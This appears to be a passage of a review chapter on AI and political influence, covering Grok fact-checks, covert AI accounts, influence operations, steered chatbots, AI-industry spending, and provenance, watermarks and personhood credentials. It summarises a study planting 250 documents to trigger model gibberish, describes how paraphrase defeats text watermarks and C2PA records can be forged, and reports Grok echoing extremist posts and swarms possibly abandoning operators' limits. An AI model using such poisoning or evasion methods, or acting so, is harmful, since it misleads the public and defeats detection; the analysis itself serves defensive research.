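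The thumbs ratings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some people may also want to hand over a decision and still be content with that a year later.

### Grok as a referee on X

On X, anyone can tag Grok, the assistant built by xAI, in the middle of an argument and get a public reply within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity's similar bot to fact-check something between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots.

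*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sorted 169,137 requests to Grok from spring 2025 by purpose. Most often, people wanted information (37 percent). In 18 percent of requests they asked whether something was true, and in 13 percent they wanted help with a debate, with questions such as "Who is right?" In a thread from *@grokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Grok which of three Nigerian presidential candidates it would choose on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok narrowly favored Peter Obi.

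The accuracy of the replies is hard to judge because professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another. In the first version of their paper, which used 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64 percent of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that a later version, which used 188 posts, put the figures at 57.9 and 59.3 percent. By the later figures, Grok agreed with a professional nearly as often as a second professional would have. But Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 53 percent of the posts they both checked, and in 14 percent of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Breaking news may be even harder to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes people using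 Grok to check posts during a flood of recycled war footage and AI-generated images of strikes.

Wack and Warren examined 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post true 51 percent of the time, so people were about as likely to doubt an accurate post as a false one. An accurate assistant could therefore help by confirming true claims as well as rejecting false ones. However, only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gave the reader nothing to check.

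People who ask an AI assistant for a ruling don't always accept it. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) classified 41,735 exchanges from late 2025 and found that 19 percent involved a user seeking support for an argument. One user had Grok list anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten names at a time. Users who disliked Grok's answers often argued with it or accused it of serving Elon Musk or the mainstream media. Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy, and Grok frequently defended its answers. One reason may be that the arguments are public, so flattering one side is likely to annoy the other.

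Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after two days, while the posts that began the threads had a median of 39,304 views. Bobek and colleagues found that 77 percent of users in their random sample of Grok's replies had called on it only once, but such a sample would miss much of what a frequent user asked.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines. On X, Republicans were more likely to consult Grok and Democrats to consult Perplexity, and if each party trusts a different bot, neither bot can settle disputes between them.

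People who ask Grok may also contribute less to shared fact-checking. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that activity in Community Notes, where X users write and rate corrections, fell below its previous trend in the three months after Grok arrived. Renault and colleagues saw a similar drop but could not establish that Grok caused it.

### From one person's deference to a society's loss of influence

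Most of the worrying conversations with Claude were about partners, families and careers, not governments or newspapers. Sharma and colleagues connect these personal subjects to the public ones through work, arguing that people will compete with teams that combine humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with autonomous AI.

Suppose a newspaper editor lets her AI assistant decide who is to blame for the deaths at a hospital, and publishes its verdict under her own name. Her paper can cover more stories for less money than one whose editor works through the evidence herself. If the other paper closes, readers are left with the assistant's judgement, even though a person signed every article. Culturally important work could drift away from human values in this way while people still appeared to be doing it.

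For this to happen, the teams' work would have to differ from people's own judgement in a consistent direction, which is more likely if most editors use the same few models. The teams would also have to win readers, customers or votes despite the difference. Chat logs can't show whether either condition is met. Sharma and colleagues cite a claim that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to write speeches, but a politician can agree with a speech that AI wrote.

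Researchers could come closer with a trial that gives assistants to some newsrooms or council offices and not others, and compares the decisions each group makes with what its members say they value, both at the time and months later. Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials, interviews with users, and studies that follow people across many conversations. Such long-term studies matter because the effects may compound. For example, someone who leaves a job on an assistant's advice makes her next decision in a situation the advice created.

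Sharma and colleagues note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, so low rates of deference would not rule it out. For example, a reporter who sees her situation clearly and acts on her own values can still lose her job to AI.

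## Documented cases of covert AI accounts and of steered chatbots

People who consult Claude or tag Grok know they are dealing with a machine, but other AI accounts pose as people. Some chatbot owners have also changed their chatbots' answers without telling users. AI companies and executives spend money on elections and media as well. Journalists, researchers and AI companies that investigate such activity can often establish what someone did, but seldom what effect it had.

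### How an AI swarm could fake public agreement

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, defines an AI swarm as a group of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate and adapt to the replies they get. Under this definition, a swarm also needs little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Operators of older bots had many accounts post the same message, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Each account in a swarm could instead have its own history, slang and posting times. The swarm could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked.

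Suppose the managers of a failing hospital want to prevent a public inquiry. They could use AI accounts to pose as a retired nurse in a patients' group, a worried taxpayer in a conservative forum and a trade unionist in a left-wing one. Over several months, all three accounts would come to the conclusion that an inquiry would waste money. Residents would see agreement across party lines where none exists, and people often adjust their opinions to what others seem to think.

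Fake agreement also makes a group's combined judgement worse, because related errors don't cancel out as well as unrelated ones. If n estimates are equally uncertain, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred opinions are worth about nine independent ones. A swarm would raise the correlation while making the number of opinions look larger.

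Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional, and earlier operations give some reason to doubt that they will occur. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI would remove the limits of cost and speed on such an operation, but those limits may not be the main reason the 2016 operation failed to change minds. The operation also aimed to spread distrust, which is harder to measure.

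The article's first proposed defence is for platforms to monitor traffic continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits. This would not require anyone to judge whether a post was true. But operators could train swarms to imitate real grassroots campaigns, and a detector could mistake a real campaign for a swarm. Platforms could also offer "AI shields" that label or hide posts from likely swarms, though a swarm could file false reports against its opponents. Other proposals include testing detectors on simulated swarms and requiring stronger evidence of who runs an account, possibly including proof that the user is human.

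Schroeder and colleagues also want an independent "AI Influence Observatory" to pool evidence, and measures to make manipulation less profitable. Platforms could refuse to pay for swarm content, give fake engagement less weight in ranking and publish audited figures on bot traffic. The riskiest idea is to answer a campaign with openly labelled AI agents, because a government could use them against its critics. Platforms may resist these measures because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and politicians who benefit from manipulation may not want to restrict it.

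### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Some of the best evidence that AI accounts can pass as people comes from an academic experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the team posted more than 1,700 comments and that the forum had 3.8 million members. Some accounts invented relevant experience, including one that claimed to be a survivor of sexual assault and another that claimed to be a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

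The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher. A draft paper claimed that the AI comments were several times as persuasive as human ones. It measured persuasion by the awards users give when a comment changes their mind, so it covered only people who had asked for counterarguments.

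The case is better evidence about detection than about persuasion, since the accounts lasted four months in a closely moderated forum. However, researchers reviewed the comments before posting them (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*), so the accounts were not a swarm.

### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a "Smart Propaganda System". According to Lawfare's summary, it collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates lasting personas. The *New York Times* reported on the documents in August 2025, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security later made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

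The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the research group Doublethink Lab, reports that the leaked documents include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. It also reports a database of about 23 million Taiwanese household records. The clients named in the documents include a psychological warfare unit of the Chinese army.

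GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not independently verify the documents (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). According to an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the company's active operations seemed to be confined to the Indo-Pacific. A company that sells influence has a reason to exaggerate what it can do. If the documents are genuine, they are good evidence of intent and preparation, but they don't show that GoLaxy changed anyone's opinion.

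### What OpenAI found among its users

OpenAI can see what its users type, so its threat reports sometimes include the operators' own plans and progress reports. The company rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays on one platform and spreads no further, to 6. The scale measures spread and real-world impact, not changes in opinion. The ratings below come from *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and later OpenAI reports.

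| Reported in 2026 | What the operators did | Measured reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Defended an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Single-digit reactions to typical Facebook posts, but some articles on regional news sites | 4 |
| February | Criticised the West in Africa, partly under the name of an invented scholar | Little on social media, but articles on African news sites | 4 |
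| February | Wrote posts for Russia's Rybar network | More than 150,000 views for one post | 3 |
| June | Blamed AI data centres for Americans' electricity costs | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| August | Promoted a supposed think tank with a "sovereignty index" | Few views for typical posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | 3 |
| October | Ran a front research centre in Latin America | Public comments by politicians in several countries | 5 |

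A post's reach depended mainly on access to an existing audience. In the Rybar case, an operator generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six appeared on X from different accounts. The most-viewed post came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed, with 57 views, came from an account with 827.

The most successful operation relied mostly on deceiving people. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Russian operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland. The operatives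 used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. Those reports are unreliable because the operatives also asked the model to find incidents they could falsely take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

An Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles under the names of seven invented journalists and pitch them to newspaper editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles. Newsrooms with few editors are presumably easier to fool, so staff cuts could make such operations more effective even if AI stopped improving.

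Most covert posts reach almost nobody. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 percent, drew more than 300 shares or comments. Harassment may work better, because it needs to reach only its target. The same user described spreading a fake obituary of a living dissident, and claimed that some targets had reduced their activity or given up. OpenAI matched several of these claims to material online but could not confirm them all.

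ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead with other tools. The evidence has a gap because OpenAI sees only operators who use its products, and a careful group could run a freely available model on its own computers. OpenAI also has an interest in some of its findings. For example, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns criticism of data centres and of OpenAI itself, though OpenAI acknowledges in it that the operators exploited genuine public worries and had hardly any effect.

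In all these cases, people set the aims and directed much of the work. None fits the full definition of a swarm, so Schroeder and colleagues' account remains mostly a forecast.

### Owners and governments that steer chatbots

The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience, so it doesn't need fake accounts to reach people. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. In May Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the company started publishing them.

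In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and blamed instructions that were active for 16 hours and led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. These incidents show that a few lines of instructions can change an assistant's public answers within hours, sometimes in ways its owner did not want, but nobody measured whether the answers changed readers' beliefs.

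Less conspicuous changes may matter more. That same month, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. By the next day Grok was naming low birth rates instead. The *New York Times* asked Grok a set of political questions under successive versions of its instructions, and found that by 11 July the answers to more than half had moved to the right. Reporters could run this test because xAI had published the instructions. If a company changed an assistant through training instead, reporters would have no such text to compare.

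Governments can steer assistants by regulating or buying them. Since August 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on political questions and found that the Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. This is a much weaker form of control because it covers government purchases, not what the public may use. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

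### Websites written for machines

Outsiders can try to influence an assistant through the text it learns from or searches. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, copies articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for language models. They expect false stories to enter a model when its developer next trains it, but they did not measure this.

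NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, and reported in March 2025 that a third of the answers repeated them. In the *HKS Misinformation Review* that August, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed the implication that the network had successfully manipulated the models. In their test of four chatbots, 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. They found these references mostly when a question closely matched a claim that reliable outlets had hardly covered, and concluded that the cause was probably a shortage of good sources.

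The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard used only claims already found on the network, and some of its questions were leading or designed to produce disinformation, so its figure is a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. But where good sources are scarce, someone who wants to mislead the public might need only a few web pages.

Neither study separates what a model learned in training from what it found by searching. This matters because a search company can block a website in a day, but removing an idea from a trained model is much harder. In an experiment published in October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. That behaviour was narrow, and no other training text competed with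 the planted documents. To change what a model states about the war in Ukraine, planted documents would have to outweigh a great deal of accurate reporting.

It can also be hard to tell what a fake site is for. In *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, a blogger who had been fooled by the AI-generated site speculates that its purpose was to feed propaganda to language models.

### Political spending by AI companies and their leaders

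People who profit from AI also try to influence the laws that govern it. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new network of political funds called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would spend $100 million to elect politicians friendly to AI. Its funds include super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter regulation. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be used on elections.

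The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary in June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, 39 percent to 35 percent. The side that spent less won, so the result is weak evidence that money decided the race. Other candidates may still have learned that regulating AI attracts expensive opposition.

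NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports spending and results after the November elections. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress had won, with two races still undecided. Public First had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates had won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It also spent $4.1 million on a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state.

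Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give the same amount again, but withdrew the second gift after OpenAI's employees objected. This is a small example of implicit alignment, because a company that needs its staff has to consider their views.

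Voters remained hostile to the industry despite the spending. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI will do society more harm than good. But the two networks gave voters a choice between two groups funded largely by technology money, both of which promote AI.

### Media that AI companies own or fund

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show that often interviews the industry's leaders. PPC Land cites a *Financial Times* report that the price was in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". OpenAI promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, but placed it under Chris Lehane, who leads the company's communications. The show was also to help with OpenAI's marketing and, The Decoder reports, to close its own advertising business. It will presumably then depend on OpenAI for its income, which gives OpenAI a means of influence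 but is not evidence that the coverage has changed.

Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* investigated The Wire by Acutus, a site with AI-generated articles attacking critics of the AI industry. A campaigner received an interview request from a "reporter" called Michael Chen, who was apparently a bot. The head of a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, promoted the site. Novus works for a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Futurism calls these links "not a smoking gun". According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), both OpenAI and Leading the Future distanced themselves from the site. Its reach seems to have been tiny, as only four posts on X linked to it.

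WIRED reported that Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, courted left-leaning lifestyle influencers through intermediaries without disclosing who funded the advertisements. Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, cites the investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Transformer that neither the company nor Brockman had donated to Build American AI.

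### Who gains power and how hard it is to undo

So far, covert accounts, steered chatbots and political money have mostly given power to people rather than to AI systems. Steered chatbots concentrate that power the most, because one owner can change the answers that millions of users receive without persuading an editor or recruiting staff. Many rival groups can run covert accounts, and political donors have to compete with one another and contend with public opinion.

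Covert accounts could shift influence to AI systems most directly. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms of these accounts might develop their own norms and abandon the limits their operators set, though no documented influence operation has gone that far. In a milder case, Grok's praise of Hitler suggests that an owner can change an assistant without controlling the result. Political money could shift influence to AI systems indirectly, by preventing laws that would keep people in certain jobs and involved in certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect when companies use the profits of automation to influence politics.

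Super PAC spending is the easiest to notice because American law requires these groups to report it, although payments through non-profits can stay hidden. Platforms can delete covert accounts quickly once they find them. The Chinese operation against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days, by its own count. A clumsy change to a chatbot attracts attention within hours, and its owner can reverse it just as quickly. Users may never detect a subtle change, and their only recourse is to switch to another assistant.

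Political influence may be the hardest kind to reverse, even when everyone can see it. A federal law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance. A donor can therefore prevent regulation that voters want by blocking it at just one of these stages.

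## Tests of labels, watermarks and proof of personhood

Covert AI accounts depend on readers not knowing who or what is addressing them. Engineers have developed several tools to give readers more information. Signed provenance attaches to a file a record of where it came from. A watermark hides a signal in AI output that software can detect. A personhood credential lets someone show that they are a real person without giving their name. Platforms can also put visible labels on AI content, and researchers have tested how readers respond to them.

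### How a signed record travels with a photograph

The main standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The group calls its provenance records Content Credentials.

When a reporter photographs, say, a crowded hospital corridor with a camera that supports the standard, the camera records a few statements, such as that it created the picture. It also computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single pixel. It then signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key could have produced it. A certificate from a recognised authority shows whose key it is.

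If an editor crops the picture, her software can add a second signed record that refers to the first. A reader's software, called a validator, recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the authority on a trusted list. If someone changed the picture without signing the change, the hashes won't match.

A valid record does not prove that a picture is truthful. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that its standard does not determine whether the signer's statements are true. A hospital manager could photograph the same corridor at dawn, when it was empty, and get an equally valid record.

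### Where the record gets lost

Social media platforms usually compress or resize the pictures people upload, which creates a new file. The new file loses the record of its origin unless the platform's software copies it over. Taking a screenshot also loses the record. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora. All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to see.

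In autumn 2025 Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

Some of the failures began with the companies whose tools made the images. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's generator marks its images in a different part of the file, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently don't read. The images were fairly easy cases because they came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all support labelling. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, but nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many it missed.

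A platform can sometimes recover a picture's lost record. The signer can store a copy of the record in a database and hide an identifying number in the picture as a watermark. The platform can then use that number to find the copy. If the watermark is gone too, software can search for similar pictures, though C2PA recommends that a person check the matches.

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) examined 60 possible combinations of results from these three checks. Only 20 gave high confidence that a file was the one its signer had signed. Their employer, Microsoft, helped found C2PA, so it had no obvious reason to understate how well the method works.

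### Forged and misleading records

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to defeat the standard. A camera maker can revoke a certificate after someone misuses it, but validators don't have to check whether a certificate has been revoked. After Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still accepted the signature and another rejected it, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

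Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location stored in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and the validator did not detect the change. Other records expired, so an unchanged image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later. The researchers advise against relying on the standard for journalism yet. They report that the January 2026 version included some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

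An accurate record of AI editing can still mislead viewers. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a real photograph and uses AI to change an unimportant detail. The software correctly records the AI edit, and a platform that shows only an "AI" label then leads viewers to dismiss real evidence. Showing which part of the picture changed would help, but only if viewers looked at that information.

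### How a watermark hides in ordinary words

Text is harder to protect than pictures because anyone can copy the words without the file. A text watermark therefore has to be in the choice of words.

A language model writes by calculating the probability of each possible next word and then picking one. In a watermark design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into green and red words, then makes the green ones slightly more probable. Where only one word makes sense, the model will usually still choose it. The division changes with each word, so a reader sees nothing unusual.

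A checker with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-word text by a person should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance less than once in ten million attempts, since 140 is almost six standard deviations above the average. Short posts contain too few words for a reliable test. In a 20-word post, the same share of green words, 14 or more, would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

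Light editing leaves much of the watermark's signal intact. If an editor changed 40 scattered words in the 200-word text, up to 80 words would lose their bias toward green, because changing a word also changes which words count as green in the next position. The text would still have about 124 green words, and fewer than one in a thousand unwatermarked texts of that length would have that many by chance.

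If a thorough paraphrase left only 50 words with their bias, the expected count would fall to 110, and about 9 percent of human-written texts would score at least as high. Young and colleagues say that every method of watermarking text is vulnerable to paraphrasing and works less well on short passages. Watermarks in images and sound are more robust, but researchers have removed them with little loss of quality.

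A watermark's designers can calculate its rate of false alarms, which is an advantage over detectors such as Pangram that recognise a style of writing. But a watermark only identifies output from models whose developers add one. Several of Google's competitors are adopting its watermark, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026). A propagandist can still download a model without a watermark and run it on their own computer.

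Companies also have to decide who may use the checker. If anyone can use it, an attacker can keep editing a text or picture until it passes, but if only the company can, everyone else has to trust the company's results. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 AI companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

### What labels do to readers

An AI label can make readers trust an article less without making it less persuasive. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other readers did and were less interested in the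 policy, but they supported the policy about as much.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans for their views on a policy before and after they read a message supporting it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

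The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Those with the AI label were 0.1 points more persuasive than those without a label (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label might have reduced the effect, but probably by no more than about a fifth. About 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. However, the word "expert" may have offset some distrust, and few people have firm views on the policies tested.

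Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when told that AI had written them. But people can judge an argument weak and still change their minds. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, as the experiments on conversation suggest, readers may discount the source but still remember the facts.

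Labels can also affect content that doesn't carry them. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users six real photographs and six AI images, all formatted as Instagram posts. Two groups saw labels on three of the AI images. Belief that the pictured events had happened fell by about 0.27 standard deviations for the labelled images and rose by about a fifth as much for the unlabelled ones.

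On those figures, a platform has to label more than one in six AI images to reduce average belief in them. At exactly one in six, the five unlabelled images together gain as much credibility as the labelled one loses. Instagram labelled one in seven in the March audit. This comparison is rough because the participants saw labels on half of the AI images, and rarer labels would probably raise belief in unlabelled images less. Some of the extra credibility also goes to real photographs, which is desirable.

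*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, which likewise found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labelling an AI image also made people less likely to believe the post it illustrated, even when the post was true. If a newspaper used a labelled AI picture to illustrate an accurate article about hospital deaths, readers might be less likely to believe that the deaths happened.

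Readers are often suspicious of images even without a label. In an experiment by Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), 2,870 British adults saw a news article with either a real photograph or a similar AI image. Many of those who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-made, and labels did little to correct these mistakes. Thinking that a picture was AI-made reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter by about 10 percentage points, whether or not the belief was correct.

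### How to prove personhood without a name

Provenance labels and watermarks do little against someone who runs a thousand accounts and paraphrases everything they post. A personhood credential limits how many accounts one person can have. *Personhood credentials* (2024) defines it as a digital certificate showing that the issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer.

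To get a credential, a person first has to convince an issuer that they are real. The issuer could be a government office that can identify them from their passport. *Linking Souls to Humans* (2023) describes other ways to check, including scans of palms, irises or fingerprints, and analysis of people's social connections. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses iris scans.

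In a typical design, her phone then creates a secret number, and the issuer signs a disguised form of it so that the issuer can't recognise the number later. When she joins a patients' forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that she holds a signed number without revealing it. The phone also combines the number with the forum's name to produce a code. If she tries to open a second account there, her phone will produce the same code and the forum can refuse. Her code will be different on another forum, so the two forums can't tell that they share a member.

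This privacy would let the hospital managers who posed as a nurse, a taxpayer and a trade unionist on three forums do so with a single credential, because each forum would receive a different code. To fill one forum with false members, they would need a credential for each account, but they could pay people to lend them theirs. Credentials would make an AI swarm more expensive, though nobody knows by how much. They also show only that a person is responsible for an account, and that person could still let AI write everything.

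### Who bears the costs

People who can't or won't use these tools may lose their audience. Someone who films police violence on an old phone, for example, has no signed record. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that this problem is hard to avoid because records are easy to remove. The system deters cheats only if platforms treat a missing record as suspicious, and then honest people need records too. Young and colleagues warn that as records become common, people may grow more sceptical of footage without one. To keep viewers from dismissing real footage, they call for media literacy and for more research and agreement on how to display the results of checks. Personhood credentials would also shut out people without documents, unless several issuers had different requirements.

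Tools that trace content can also expose its author. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes that generated content carry hidden information identifying the user, so that investigators can trace harmful content. A government could use the same information to find a satirist. The usual reply is that provenance need not include a name and that zero-knowledge proofs reveal none. But privacy measures can weaken security. The standard lets cameras leave a photo's location outside the signed part so that people can remove it, which allowed Golaszewski and colleagues to forge a location. They suggest using extra signatures so that people could remove the location but not forge it.

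A few companies have a great deal of influence over the system. In 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had seats on C2PA's 11-member steering committee, and TikTok joined it in July 2026. C2PA says that more than 300 organisations and individuals take part, and that any certificate authority that meets its requirements can join the trusted list. This makes it harder to stop a small newspaper from signing its pictures, but the newspaper still can't make a platform display the signature.

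Labelling also burdens honest people more than dishonest ones. A writer who discloses that she used AI may lose readers' trust, which is one reason newspapers so rarely disclose it, while a propagandist avoids that loss by not disclosing. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), most platforms at the time relied on users to label their own AI images. Provenance for real photographs gives people a better incentive, because an honest photographer gains credibility by signing her work.

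### Knowing who is speaking and having a say

People need to check evidence to keep control of their institutions, and provenance records help them do so. If a health ministry denied that a hospital corridor was crowded, a digitally signed photograph would strengthen a reporter's case, but the signature would not fund her work or get the photograph into people's feeds.

Watermarks could help researchers measure how much of a society's writing comes from AI, as Kulveit and colleagues recommend. Developers could also use them to keep AI text out of training data, which would weaken the feedback loop in the lock-in hypothesis. Neither use would work for text from models that don't add watermarks.

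Labels might preserve some demand for human work by letting readers choose it, but this effect may not last. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb hosts' profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if people believed they were reading a mixture of human and AI writing. If readers came to assume that AI wrote everything, the label might no longer lower their trust.

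Of these tools, personhood credentials bear most directly on political influence, because they matter most where officials count people. A ministry consulting residents about closing a hospital could use them to accept only one submission from each, so a company running a swarm of AI accounts could not outnumber the residents. The ministry could still ignore the result. And if a thousand residents asked the same AI assistant to write their submissions, all the submissions would pass the check, even if every argument came from the assistant.

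## Trials of shared fact-checking and AI-assisted deliberation

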